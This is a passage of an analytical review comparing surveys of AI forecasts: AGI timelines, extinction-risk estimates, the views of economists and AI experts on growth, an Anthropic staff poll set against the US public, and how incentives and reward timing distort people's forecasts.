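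Pooling the groups hides most of the difference between them. The AGI participants supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and the overall median year was 2040, the same as theirs. The other three groups had medians between 2048 and 2050.

### Sector, region and reflection in ESPAI

ESPAI's organisers invite authors from large mainstream venues, so the results depend less on who attends a specialised conference. They ran the survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, covers no later round.

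In all three rounds, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the Asian-educated group's date was 11 years earlier than that of everyone else combined. Of the people who answered the question, 624 had studied in Asia, 499 in Europe and 414 in North America, which are large groups for such surveys.

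The region where someone earned their first degree can differ from their nationality or current workplace. Someone who earned a first degree in Beijing and now works for a Californian company counts as Asian-educated. The 11-year gap therefore doesn't measure a difference between Chinese and American industry, and it has no obvious relation to who owns shares in AI companies.

Whether respondents worked in industry or academia made much less difference. The 2023 survey included three questions about the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5% in both groups. Since more than 2,600 people answered one of the three questions, this is better evidence of agreement between sectors than LEAP's comparisons. However, the survey covers only people who publish at academic venues and does not give separate results for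 staff of the leading AI companies.

The median estimate for extinction did differ between other groups. It was 10% among people who had studied in Asia and 5% among those who had studied in Europe or North America. It was 9% among respondents who said they had given the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought, and 5% among those who had given it little or very little. More thought may lead to better estimates, but as Grace and colleagues point out about a similar result, people may also think a lot about the issue because it already worries them.

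A small difference in opinion can double a median. Many people give round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few respondents change their answer. Something like this happened with two of the extinction questions that Grace and colleagues assigned to respondents at random. The first was about AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment, and the second was about the same outcome caused specifically by human inability to control AI. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was 47% on the first question and 51% on the second, while the median went from 5% to 10%.

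A four-point difference in the share of respondents doubled the median, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 19.4%. The medians alone don't show whether the gap between Asian-educated respondents and the rest is equally small or much larger.

The two results are also inconsistent with each other. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction through losing control can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. Yet the median answer to the narrower question was higher, by as much as the difference between regions.

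A further question asked every respondent to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and to divide 100% between five outcomes, much as Müller and Bostrom's survey had done. These gaps disappeared for the outcome "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Its median was 5% in both industry and academia, among people educated in Asia and in North America, and among those who had thought more and less about the subject. Industry respondents were a little more hopeful about the good outcomes. Their median was 12.75% for an extremely good outcome, against 10% in academia, and 30% for an outcome that is good on balance, against 25%.

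Seniority made little difference. Across the whole sample, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, compared with 56% of those with over 10,000 citations and 48% of those who had spent at least 20 years in their field. Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of citations or time in the field on when respondents expected high-level machine intelligence. But they compared quarters of a small subsample, each with 36 to 65 people, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

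Answers from the same kind of researcher can differ more between surveys than answers from different sectors differ within one survey. Grace and colleagues summarise a 2019 survey, run by another team, of 524 authors from two of the conferences that ESPAI uses. Those respondents gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 5% in ESPAI's 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

In a 2022 forecasting exercise, superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of AI causing extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks. Both expert groups were small, and the AI experts' 95% confidence interval ran from 0.49% to 10%, so it is unclear whether specialising in AI made any difference. The superforecasters' interval, from 0.10% to 0.75%, lay entirely below that of the nuclear and biological experts.

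### Economists and AI specialists under rapid progress

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* provides a more direct check on economists' supposed scepticism, because Karger, Kuusela and their co-authors asked economists and AI specialists the same questions, with and without an assumption about how fast AI will progress.

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The survey team contacted 4,866 experts and, after removing respondents who didn't meet its criteria, had 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals and 25 AI policy professionals. Thirty-eight superforecasters and 401 members of the public also took part. Most of the economists had published on AI, growth or technological change, or worked at highly ranked economics institutions. The policy professionals came from American think tanks and similar organisations. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts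 could claim $100 an hour for up to ten hours.

Participants first forecast US growth given everything they expected to happen. They then forecast it again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, and perform them as cheaply and reliably as people can today. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so participants had to judge how quickly businesses would adopt it.

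The table gives median forecasts of annual GDP growth, averaged over the five years up to each date. "AI experts" are the industry and policy professionals combined, and the economists' figures are weighted to resemble the list of people invited.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
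| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The overall growth forecasts are almost identical for 2030 and differ by at most half a percentage point for 2050. Under rapid progress, the economists' and AI experts' forecasts for 2050 differ by 1.8 points. An economy doubles in about 20 years at 3.5% annual growth and in a little over 13 years at 5.3%.

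The overall forecasts partly hide this disagreement because both groups consider rapid progress unlikely. Economists gave that scenario an average probability of 14%, and AI experts 16%. (As in LEAP, participants were strictly forecasting which scenario a panel would choose.) A 1.8-point gap in a scenario with a 15% probability adds less than 0.3 points to the gap between the overall forecasts. Someone who asked only for the overall forecast could therefore mistakenly conclude that the two professions agree about the economics of AI.

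The size of the gap is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the median 2050 forecast under rapid progress is 3.0% to 4.0% for economists and 3.5% to 7.0% for AI experts. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves more than the economists did. The middle half of their forecasts ran from 3.1% to 10%, compared with 3.0% to 4.5% for the economists. Karger and colleagues conclude that differences between groups are small relative to the disagreement within them.

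A second sample provides some evidence that the gap is real. In February 2026, LEAP's panelists answered a shortened version of the survey. The 54 economists and the 126 industry and policy specialists had the same overall median for 2050, 3.0%, but under rapid progress the economists' median was 4.0% and the specialists' was 6.0%. A separate group of 51 computer scientists had medians of 3.0% overall and 5.5% under rapid progress.

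Economists and AI experts agreed much more closely about work than about growth. About 62% of American adults are now in the labour force (working or looking for work). Under rapid AI progress, the median forecast for 2050 was 55% among economists and 54% among AI experts. The public expected a smaller fall, to 58%. So the economists' lower growth forecasts don't come from a general reluctance to predict large effects.

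Karger and colleagues split the variation in the experts' forecasts for 2050 growth by source. Disagreement among experts about growth within the same scenario accounted for 26% of the variation, while disagreement about how likely rapid progress is accounted for only 0.3%. Each expert's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario accounted for another 69%.

The growth results combine industry and policy professionals under "AI experts", which makes it hard to study the effect of incentives because the two groups have different stakes. Of the 52 experts, 47 gave usable forecasts for 2050. If about half of those 47 worked in industry and gave all the highest forecasts, the industry median would be near 10% and the policy median near 3%. The published figures are equally consistent with the reverse, or with no difference between the groups.

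The only hint of how the two differ is in the written explanations, where policy professionals mentioned a possible AI investment bubble more often than any other group did.

Even a separate figure for industry respondents would cover a mixed group. Karger and colleagues sent almost four times as many invitations to people at heavily funded AI start-ups and similar companies as to people at the companies behind leading language models. The median forecast of 27 people from this mixed group would not be a good estimate of what staff at OpenAI or Anthropic believe.

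The LEAP comparison also shows that a profession's forecasts can depend heavily on which of its members take part. The median economist gave rapid progress a 10% probability in Karger and colleagues' own sample and 20% in LEAP. The median AI expert gave it 15% and 23%, respectively. The gap between the two samples of economists was therefore larger than the gap between economists and AI experts in either survey. LEAP's panelists answered later on average, so news about AI may explain some of the difference between the two samples.

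### People who work on catastrophic risk

Forecasts by specialists from a community that formed around a concern stand out more than those of any profession. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security polled their invitees, who were leaders and prominent thinkers in work on AI safety and other threats to human survival. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them.

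The median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. These figures are several times the 5% or 10% that ESPAI's respondents gave, but the question was broader in one respect, because it covered every cause, not just AI. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

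The safety leaders also gave early dates for AGI, which the organisers defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median year by which respondents gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving was 2033, and almost three-quarters gave 2035 or earlier. LEAP's experts gave a median of 2050 that spring, even though LEAP's definition of AGI left out physical work. Several of the safety leaders said they had given later dates because the organisers' definition included manual jobs.

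Among the safety leaders, those who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Most of the variation must come from other beliefs, such as how hard advanced AI will be to control.

National-security specialists gave a similar date but seemed less worried. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, their median best guess for AGI was 2032, and the median respondent was 90% confident that it would arrive by 2040. Only 40% saw at least a 5% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills 10 million people or more. All 59 of the safety leaders gave at least a 5% chance to extinction or permanent disempowerment, which in most versions would be far worse. The two questions cover different causes, so the comparison is only rough.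 Still, Müller and Bostrom found something similar more than a decade earlier, when groups that gave similar dates differed widely on the consequences.

The safety leaders' views partly reflect who becomes a safety leader and who attends the summit. In a comment on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, titotal pointed out that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders. Those who worry mainly about the harms of present-day AI often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend such a summit. Another commenter thought the organisers had invited people who largely shared one outlook, which the commenter guessed represents about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Someone replying for the organisers agreed that the guest list favoured certain views, as one would expect at an event about existential risk, but said that attendees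 held a wide range of opinions.

### Sectors, communities and questions

Whether a specialist works in industry or academia does little to predict their forecast, and whether they are an economist helps mainly when the question assumes rapid progress. Attending conferences on AGI or belonging to a network devoted to preventing catastrophe is a better predictor. People usually join an AI safety network because they already hold certain beliefs about AI, whereas most economists chose their profession for reasons unrelated to AI, which explains part of the difference. Membership of a group that formed around a belief will predict that belief whether or not it is correct.

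The way a question is asked can affect forecasts more than the respondent's group does. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned some respondents to a question about automating every task and others to one about automating every occupation. Respondents gave even odds of automating every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, although the two dates should be close because occupations consist of tasks. The 69-year difference is about six times the gap between the forecasts of Asian-educated researchers and those of the rest. The date for tasks had also moved by 13 years since the previous survey, in 2022.

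In a survey of specialists, asking which conferences respondents attend and which professional networks they belong to is more useful than adding another question about employer type. It also helps to ask what they would expect if AI progressed rapidly, since two groups can give the same overall forecast and still disagree about that case.

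## AI company staff and leaders compared with the public

Few employees of the leading AI companies take part in surveys of specialists. LEAP included only 20, and ESPAI gives no separate results for them. Anthropic's poll of its own staff received 1,334 replies, enough to describe opinion at that one company.

### How Anthropic ran its two polls

Sacher and colleagues published the comparison through Anthropic's research arm on October 16, 2026. Two of the five authors, Charles Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, are university economists. Korinek also sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council.

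The two polls also differed in method. Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a detailed Korean summary, explains that the polling company Morning Consult surveyed the public between August 11 and 23, using an online panel that people choose to join. Removing repeat respondents cut 16,395 completed questionnaires to 10,980. The researchers then weighted the answers by age, sex, race, education, region and income, which can't correct for the absence of adults who don't use the internet. Anthropic polled its staff itself between August 9 and 12. Staff from every department responded, and their answers were not weighted.

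Neither NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* nor the accounts in TecnoAndroid and IT之家 report the staff response rate or whether the answers were anonymous. Non-response could exaggerate the gap between staff and the public but probably didn't create it. Among staff who replied, 91% expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. If at least 43% of staff replied, the share across the whole company is above 39% even if every non-respondent disagrees. If only 25% replied, the share among non-respondents would have to be about 22% to bring the company down to the public's level.

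The Nobel question was one of eight about tasks of increasing difficulty, starting with routine emails. For each task, respondents said when AI would be able to do it as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use AI for it. Only the public could answer "don't know", though staff could skip questions. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers excluded those answers. The public's 39% is therefore a share of people who gave an opinion, and the figure would be between 31% and 34% among everyone asked.

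Anthropic had an interest in the results. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, the company was preparing to go public when it released a companion report on its workforce the same day. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and one of the authors, gave another reason for publishing. He believes Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in adopting AI, according to IT之家, so changes inside the company may show what is coming elsewhere.

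The poll clearly improves on some of Anthropic's earlier staff surveys. In one, Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers it had recruited through internal channels and by approaching people directly. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the evaluation group METR, criticised the sample size, framing and level of detail of a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report.

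### Agreement about the present, disagreement about 2030

| Question | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, carry out and publish a scientific study | about 25% | about 25% |
| AI will be able to do so by 2027 | about 90% | 38% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Share of own working hours AI could cover by 2030 (mean) | 75% | 28% of workers' hours |
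| AI could do at least 80% of own work by 2030 | over half | 5% of workers |
| A task suited to AI takes a quarter of the time or less | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |
| Unemployment in 2030 | most say above 12% | most workers say about 8% or less |
| Growth in 2030 implied by answers (median) | 17.1% | 5.4% |

TecnoAndroid argues that privileged access to models can't fully explain the gap, because it should also affect what people think AI can do now. The argument has some force, but staff who have watched several models improve may have learned how fast AI is changing and still agree with outsiders about what it can do now. The two groups could also arrive at the same 25% for different reasons, if staff know the models' weaknesses and the public relies on impressive headlines.

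Staff and the public disagree partly about whether AI will ever do these things. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public say it never will, compared with at most 2% of staff.

The gap on respondents' own work is harder to interpret than the gap on Nobel-level discoveries, because each respondent is forecasting a different job. A roofer who says 10% and a programmer who says 80% may have the same view of AI. Workers in skilled trades, production and transport gave the lowest figures. A high figure also doesn't mean that respondents expect to be replaced. In the same poll, 95% of Anthropic's staff expected the company's headcount to grow within a year, NDTV reports.

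Among both AI company staff and the public, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong in each group. The researchers infer that the two groups have similar theories of the labour market but different experiences of what AI can do. Alternatively, people who think AI will be very important may give high answers to both questions, whatever they believe about the labour market.

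This interpretation seems to conflict with *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, but they could both be right. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* traced experts' disagreement about growth mainly to their different views of AI's economic effects, not of its rate of progress. That study analyzed variation among individual experts, while Sacher and colleagues compared two populations.

### Growth that nobody forecast

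The figure of 17.1% is the median of growth rates that the researchers calculated from the staff's answers, not a growth rate that the staff predicted themselves. The researchers used each respondent's answers on five subjects: what AI will be able to do, how widely employers will adopt it, how much it will do without supervision, how much time it saves, and how hard displaced workers will find it to get new jobs. They put these answers into Anthropic's model of the economy to calculate growth in 2030 for each person.

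At 17.1% a year, an economy doubles in about four and a half years. At 5.4% it takes about 13. The staff figure is above even the most extreme of the three scenarios that Anthropic had published with the model in September. In that scenario, as Fortune (2026) describes it, AI outperforms people at nearly every task in knowledge work and the economy grows by 15% a year. The typical American's answers come close to a milder scenario, in which GDP in 2030 is 10% higher than it would be without AI, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

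People give much lower figures when researchers ask them about growth directly. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the median respondent in every group, including the public, expected annual growth of about 2.5% by 2030. The two surveys ran months apart and the periods don't match exactly, but the method probably explains much of the difference. Someone may believe that AI cuts the time for a task in half without expecting the national economy to grow much faster, but the model turns that belief into a forecast of rapid growth.

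The calculation also leaves out people who did not answer every question the model uses. It included 1,093 of the staff (82%) but only 3,259 (about 59%) of the roughly 5,500 members of the public who were asked about 2030. If the people left out know less about AI and expect less from it, the public's median is too high and the true gap is wider.

Answers about time savings contributed more to the growth gap than any others, and people may not judge their own time savings well. METR (2026) surveyed people about how much AI raises the value of their work, and its own staff gave lower estimates than any other subgroup, even though they work close to AI. METR suspects that its staff had in mind earlier findings of a gap between how much people think AI speeds them up and how much it does. It also found tentative signs that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

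### A like-for-like comparison

The 47-point gap on respondents' own work is between staff at a technology company and the entire American workforce. TecnoAndroid gives the figures for Americans whose work is more similar to that of the company's staff.

| US comparison group | Share of own work AI could do by 2030 | Gap to Anthropic staff (75%) | Part of the original gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
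| All workers | 28% | 47 points | none |
| Workers in computing, engineering and science | 33% | 42 points | 11% |
| Regular AI users among them | 40% | 35 points | 26% |

Matching on occupation and AI use removes 12 of the 47 points, or about a quarter.

The match is imperfect, partly because Anthropic's figure still includes its sales, finance and recruitment staff. Only 56% of its employees are in technical roles, according to Financial Express. If the technical staff averaged 80% and everyone else about 69%, the overall average would be 75%. The gap between Anthropic's technical staff and technical workers who use AI regularly would then be 40 points, so matching would have removed only 7 of the 47 points.

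The other problem is that "regular use" covers very different habits, including those of a scientist who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email every morning. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, the AI agents working interactively with Anthropic's employees ran for six hours for every hour the employees worked. A comparison with Americans who use AI that intensively might narrow the gap much more, but few such people exist.

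People who use AI also tend to expect more of AI in general. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% think it will be able to do at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who have never tried it and 96% of Anthropic's staff. Experience may raise people's expectations, or people with high expectations may be more likely to use AI.

### What else separates staff from other workers

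It would be easy to attribute the remaining 35 points to equity, but Anthropic's staff differ from other technical workers in several other ways.

AI company staff and leaders often try models before release. Many participants in the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected the leading labs to keep their most capable models internal. If that happens, staff and outsiders will judge increasingly different systems.

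Staff also have far more AI to work with than the public. Since April 2026, Claude usage inside Anthropic has been worth more per month, at customer prices, than the company's personnel costs excluding stock, according to share-offering documents reported in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The value of that usage rose more than 250-fold between January and September.

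AI has already changed these employees' jobs. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, so an engineer there who expects AI to cover 75% of her work by 2030 may not be extrapolating far. Output per employee has grown more slowly outside engineering. Between December 2025 and May 2026, code changes per engineer rose about fivefold, while deals closed per salesperson rose 1.7-fold and hires per recruiter 1.4-fold. Wilmers and colleagues also found that reading agents' output is a new bottleneck, since even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

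Finally, the staff chose to work at Anthropic, and people who expect little from AI have less reason to apply. Some evidence of how much this kind of selection can matter comes from a shorter version of the questionnaire, which Anthropic put on its website in September. Within 48 hours, 23,075 visitors from 146 countries completed it, and their median answers implied growth of 12.5%, which is 61% of the way from the public's figure to the staff's. Presumably very few of the visitors work for Anthropic, but some probably work elsewhere in AI, and the sample isn't limited to Americans. Still, people who have no Anthropic equity and simply found the subject interesting can give much higher forecasts than the public.

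Claude users are another group between the staff and the public. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* describes an Anthropic survey of about 9,700 of them. About half said AI could already do at least 30% of their tasks, and about a quarter expected it to take over most of their work within 12 months. The heaviest users were the most optimistic about their own careers.

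Equity could still account for some of the 35 points, but the poll isn't enough to tell how many, because everyone in it who has the access and the budget also works for Anthropic.

### Company and university experts in Pew's survey

Pew's 2024 survey allows a more direct comparison between experts in companies and those in universities. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a study of how the public and AI practitioners see the technology, describes the samples as more than 5,000 members of Pew's standing panel and more than 1,000 authors of AI publications, all living in the United States. (The "nearly 100" experts in WSOC-TV's report is a mistake.)

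56% of the experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The share was 63% among private-sector experts and 55% among university experts. It was therefore 38 points higher among university experts than among the public, and only another 8 points higher among private-sector experts. Salaries from AI companies can't explain the 38-point gap, although university experts' research careers depend on interest in AI.

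Even the 8-point gap between sectors may not be entirely due to the employer. Among the experts, 63% of men were positive, compared with 36% of women. If the private-sector group had a higher share of men, that would explain part of the gap. To explain all of it, the share would have to be about 30 percentage points higher in the private sector, which seems a lot.

Pew asked whether AI's effects would be good, while Anthropic mostly asked what AI would be able to do. A person can expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and still dread the consequences. Wiblin's summary of his interview with Pew's Eileen Yam attributes much of the public's apprehension to fears that AI will erode basic human abilities and that nobody can control it. People may hold such fears because they expect AI to become powerful, so the low share of positive answers is poor evidence that the public expects slow progress.

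### What company leaders have predicted

Company leaders also make forecasts in speeches and interviews. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. He has also warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in 2025 that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear even as society became far richer. This prediction is hard to score because it has no date as quoted in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

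Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, said in a lecture at Oxford in May 2026 that AI could contribute, alongside people, to a Nobel-worthy discovery within the next 12 months, according to Mediafax's *Risc existențial. Anthropic avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea depăși oamenii*. His deadline is much shorter than the one in the staff's answers about 2030, but his claim is weaker in two respects. Clark spoke of AI helping people, while the survey asked when AI could match a skilled professional. And "could" might mean a probability of 10% or 90%.

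Leaders of the same company don't always agree. Insurance Business' *Is AI going to lead to 20% unemployment* describes a split between Anthropic's Amodei and Clark over unemployment. In July 2026 McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*, saw a sharp tension with Amodei's warnings, but both could be right because Amodei was warning about the future and McCrory was describing what had happened so far.

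A chief executive's public forecast carries different stakes from an answer in a staff poll, because investors, customers, legislators and potential recruits may act on it. A leader can therefore benefit from giving a forecast they don't believe, a practice called strategic reporting. Pessimistic forecasts can bring benefits too. Mediafax reports that some supporters of faster AI development accuse Anthropic of using alarming predictions to justify strict rules that would favour it over competitors. Leaders also risk having journalists quote their failed predictions back at them.

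An employee has little reason to misreport their views in a poll of 1,334 people, unless their employer can see who gave which answer. One exaggerated answer changes the published share by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the employee will never have to defend it in public. Wishful thinking is harder to rule out, because a respondent can sincerely believe something that suits them.

Leaders' public statements may also influence their staff. Most of Anthropic's employees expect unemployment above 12% in 2030, which fits the range given by their chief executive, Dario Amodei. They may have drawn the same conclusion from the same evidence, adopted his view, or joined the company because they already shared it. In each case, 1,334 answers from one company provide less independent evidence than the same number from people across the industry.

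### Why LEAP found so small a difference

LEAP found no systematic difference between its industry experts and its other specialists, which seems hard to reconcile with Anthropic's results. Cliff's delta puts the surveys on a common scale. On a yes-or-no question, delta is the difference between the shares of each group answering yes, so the Nobel question gives 0.91 − 0.39 = 0.52. That is more than three times the average delta of 0.16 between LEAP's experts and the public.

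The LEAP survey compared industry experts, most of whom didn't work at the leading companies, with other specialists, while Anthropic's survey compared the staff of one leading company with the general public. Pew's results suggest that the public differs from specialists of any kind much more than specialists in different sectors differ from each other.

The questions differed as well. Many LEAP questions are about events that depend on regulators, customers and prices, such as the share of trips taken in driverless cars. Sacher and colleagues asked what AI would be able to do, even if nobody used it. Early access to a new model helps more with answering that question than with predicting how quickly cities will license robotaxis.

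LEAP's first three waves also took place in 2025, before much of the change inside Anthropic. Agents there began to work more hours than employees only in March 2026, according to Financial Express. Public opinion can change quickly too. When Morning Consult repeated its survey with 7,613 adults in September 2026, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44% in about a month, more than sampling error alone would explain. The median growth implied by the public's answers rose only from 5.4% to 5.6%.

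The results are therefore compatible, but nobody can yet tell how much each of these differences contributes. Anthropic's survey had no separate sample of university AI researchers, so it can't show how far the company's staff differ from them. To find out, researchers would have to ask both groups the same questions in the same month, preferably including staff from several companies.

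## Separating incentives from knowledge, selection and wording

At least five processes could produce a gap like the 35 points that remain between Anthropic's staff and American technical workers who regularly use AI, and only two of them require a stake.

Strategic reporting is deliberate, whereas in motivated belief, respondents sincerely hold a forecast that their wishes have shaped. A confidential interview might expose strategic reporting, but it won't expose motivated belief, because respondents are unaware of it.

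Selection into a field can bias its forecasts even if nobody in it has a stake in the answer, lies or indulges in wishful thinking. AI Impacts points out that a field will lean towards optimism if only the most optimistic people enter it, even when forecasters in general are unbiased. Suppose the true chance of a breakthrough is 40%, and people's estimates are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the most optimistic tenth go to work in the field, their average estimate will be about 66%.

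Better information can produce the same difference between groups as incentives can. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2021–2023 experiment on forecasting AI test scores. By its second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities matched outcomes more closely, while superforecasters still expected too little progress. A single survey cannot distinguish a group that has learned faster from one that is more enthusiastic.

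Finally, respondents may read the question differently. Murphy and colleagues dropped a LEAP question about the share of lesson time that American schoolchildren will spend with AI tutoring tools, because forecasters had interpreted it in opposing ways. If most economists had read it one way and most computer scientists the other, the result would have looked like a disagreement between professions.

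Each cause predicts something different:

| Cause | What should shrink the gap | Where the gap should be widest |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic reporting | Anonymity, or higher pay for accuracy | Questions where the published answer affects the respondent |
| Motivated belief | Losing the stake | Questions where the outcome affects the respondent |
| Selection into a field | Little, because the gap existed before people joined | Questions about the beliefs that drew people in |
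| Better information | Publishing what insiders know | Near-term questions about unreleased systems |
| Different readings | Precise definitions and worked cases | Vague questions |

### How a stake changes a paid forecast

Strategic reporting is the easiest of the five to analyse, because simple algebra shows how far a self-interested respondent should move her answer. Suppose she believes an event has probability p, and she reports q. The survey pays her B × (1 − (q − x)²), where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. She also gains k × q whether or not the event happens, so k = $20 means 20 cents for each percentage point she reports.

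With probability p the event happens and her squared error is (1 − q)². Otherwise it is q². On average, by her own lights, it will be

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her expected payoff is therefore

B × [1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²] + kq.

Setting the derivative with respect to q equal to zero gives −2B(q − p) + k = 0, so her best report is

q = p + k/(2B).

If k is zero, she does best by reporting exactly what she believes, which makes squared error a proper scoring rule. If B is $100 and k is $20, she does best by adding 10 percentage points. For example, if she believes 40%, she reports 50%, giving up $1 of expected accuracy pay to gain $2. Reporting 60% would cost her $4 and gain her $4, leaving her no better off than if she had reported 40%. Doubling B halves the distortion. For someone who benefits from a low forecast, k is negative, so they report less than they believe.

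When B is zero, as in an unpaid survey, the formula puts no limit on exaggeration, but real people are more restrained. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) cites research showing that people strongly prefer to be honest and to be seen as honest. A dislike of lying works like an increase in B that the survey's organizers don't have to pay for.

In a large anonymous survey, k is usually close to zero too. Suppose an employee's shares would gain $100 if the published average rose by ten percentage points, which is $1,000 per unit. In a poll of 1,334 people, her answer makes up 1/1,334 of the average, so her k is about 75 cents. With B at $100, she would shade her answer by less than half a percentage point. For a chief executive speaking in public, k could be millions of dollars, and B is only the embarrassment of being wrong.

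Accuracy pay can eliminate shading, but it has no direct effect on sincere bias. If wishful thinking has raised someone's belief from 40% to 60%, she will report 60% however large B is, because she expects that answer to earn the most. The same is true of someone who joined the industry because she already believed 60%. Pay might reduce bias indirectly if it makes her examine the evidence more carefully. But a gap that remains under generous accuracy pay could still contain a lot of bias, though little of it would be deliberate.

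Rewards for accuracy do less to reduce bias when they are paid later. To someone who discounts the future at 10% a year, $100 payable in 14 years is worth about $26 today. If she receives the $20 (k) now, then under the formula she would add 38 points to her forecast instead of 10. Many of the most important questions about AI won't be resolved for at least that long.

### Rewards that arrive early

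Hoga and Lehmann found another problem with timing, which arises even when the forecaster has no stake in the outcome. Many questions about AI ask whether something will happen by a deadline. The forecaster gets credit as soon as the event happens, but has to wait until the deadline if it doesn't. An impatient forecaster therefore cares more about her score if the event happens soon, so she reports a higher probability than she believes.

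With squared error, her best report is (p + er)/(1 + er), where e is the probability of early occurrence and r is the extra value she places on early payment. Suppose she gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving by 2027 and another 20% chance of arriving between then and 2030. If she values a payment in 2027 50% more than one in 2030, her best report for "by 2030" is 0.5/1.1, or about 45%, although she believes the probability is 40%.

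To look for the effect in practice, Hoga and Lehmann studied 202 active forecasters on Metaculus, an online platform that awards reputation points for accuracy. They compared 775 questions that resolved on a fixed date, such as who would win an election, with 798 that could resolve early only if the answer was "yes". When forecasters said 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time on the fixed-date questions and 17.1% of the time on the others. After adjusting for topic and comparing forecasts by the same person, they estimated that events with a 30% chance of happening would get an average forecast of 32.9% if the date was fixed and 36.4% if they could happen early.

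Forecasters might overrate dramatic events because they are easy to imagine, which would produce the same pattern without any impatience. Hoga and Lehmann reply that the bias reversed on a limited set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen. This is good evidence for their explanation but not conclusive, because forecasters who overrate dramatic events would also underrate the chance that those events don't happen.

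In AI surveys, groups may differ in how soon they expect to be rewarded. A technology writer who predicts an early breakthrough can be proved right next year, while a sceptic who says "not before 2040" has to wait until then. Hoga and Lehmann consider four remedies: making later rewards larger, asking about fixed dates and paying only on those dates, removing rewards altogether, and correcting the forecasts afterwards. They prefer fixed dates because they are simple. LEAP mostly uses fixed dates, but not always. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a question about the year in which three companies with at most five full-time employees will each be worth $10 billion.

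### Reputation and the consensus

Forecasters also want to look well informed, which can move their answers towards or away from the consensus. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines the two effects in one model.

Suppose the consensus date for some milestone is 2045, and a forecaster's private evidence points to 2035. If the two are equally reliable, her honest forecast is 2040. Listeners who assume she is honest can work back from 2040 to the 2035 in her evidence, and they will eventually judge her by how close 2035 was to the actual date. But she expects the actual date to be near 2040, so she would prefer them to think her evidence pointed there, and to give that impression she has to announce 2042 or 2043. Listeners who realize this can trust her only about whether the consensus is too early or too late, not by how much.

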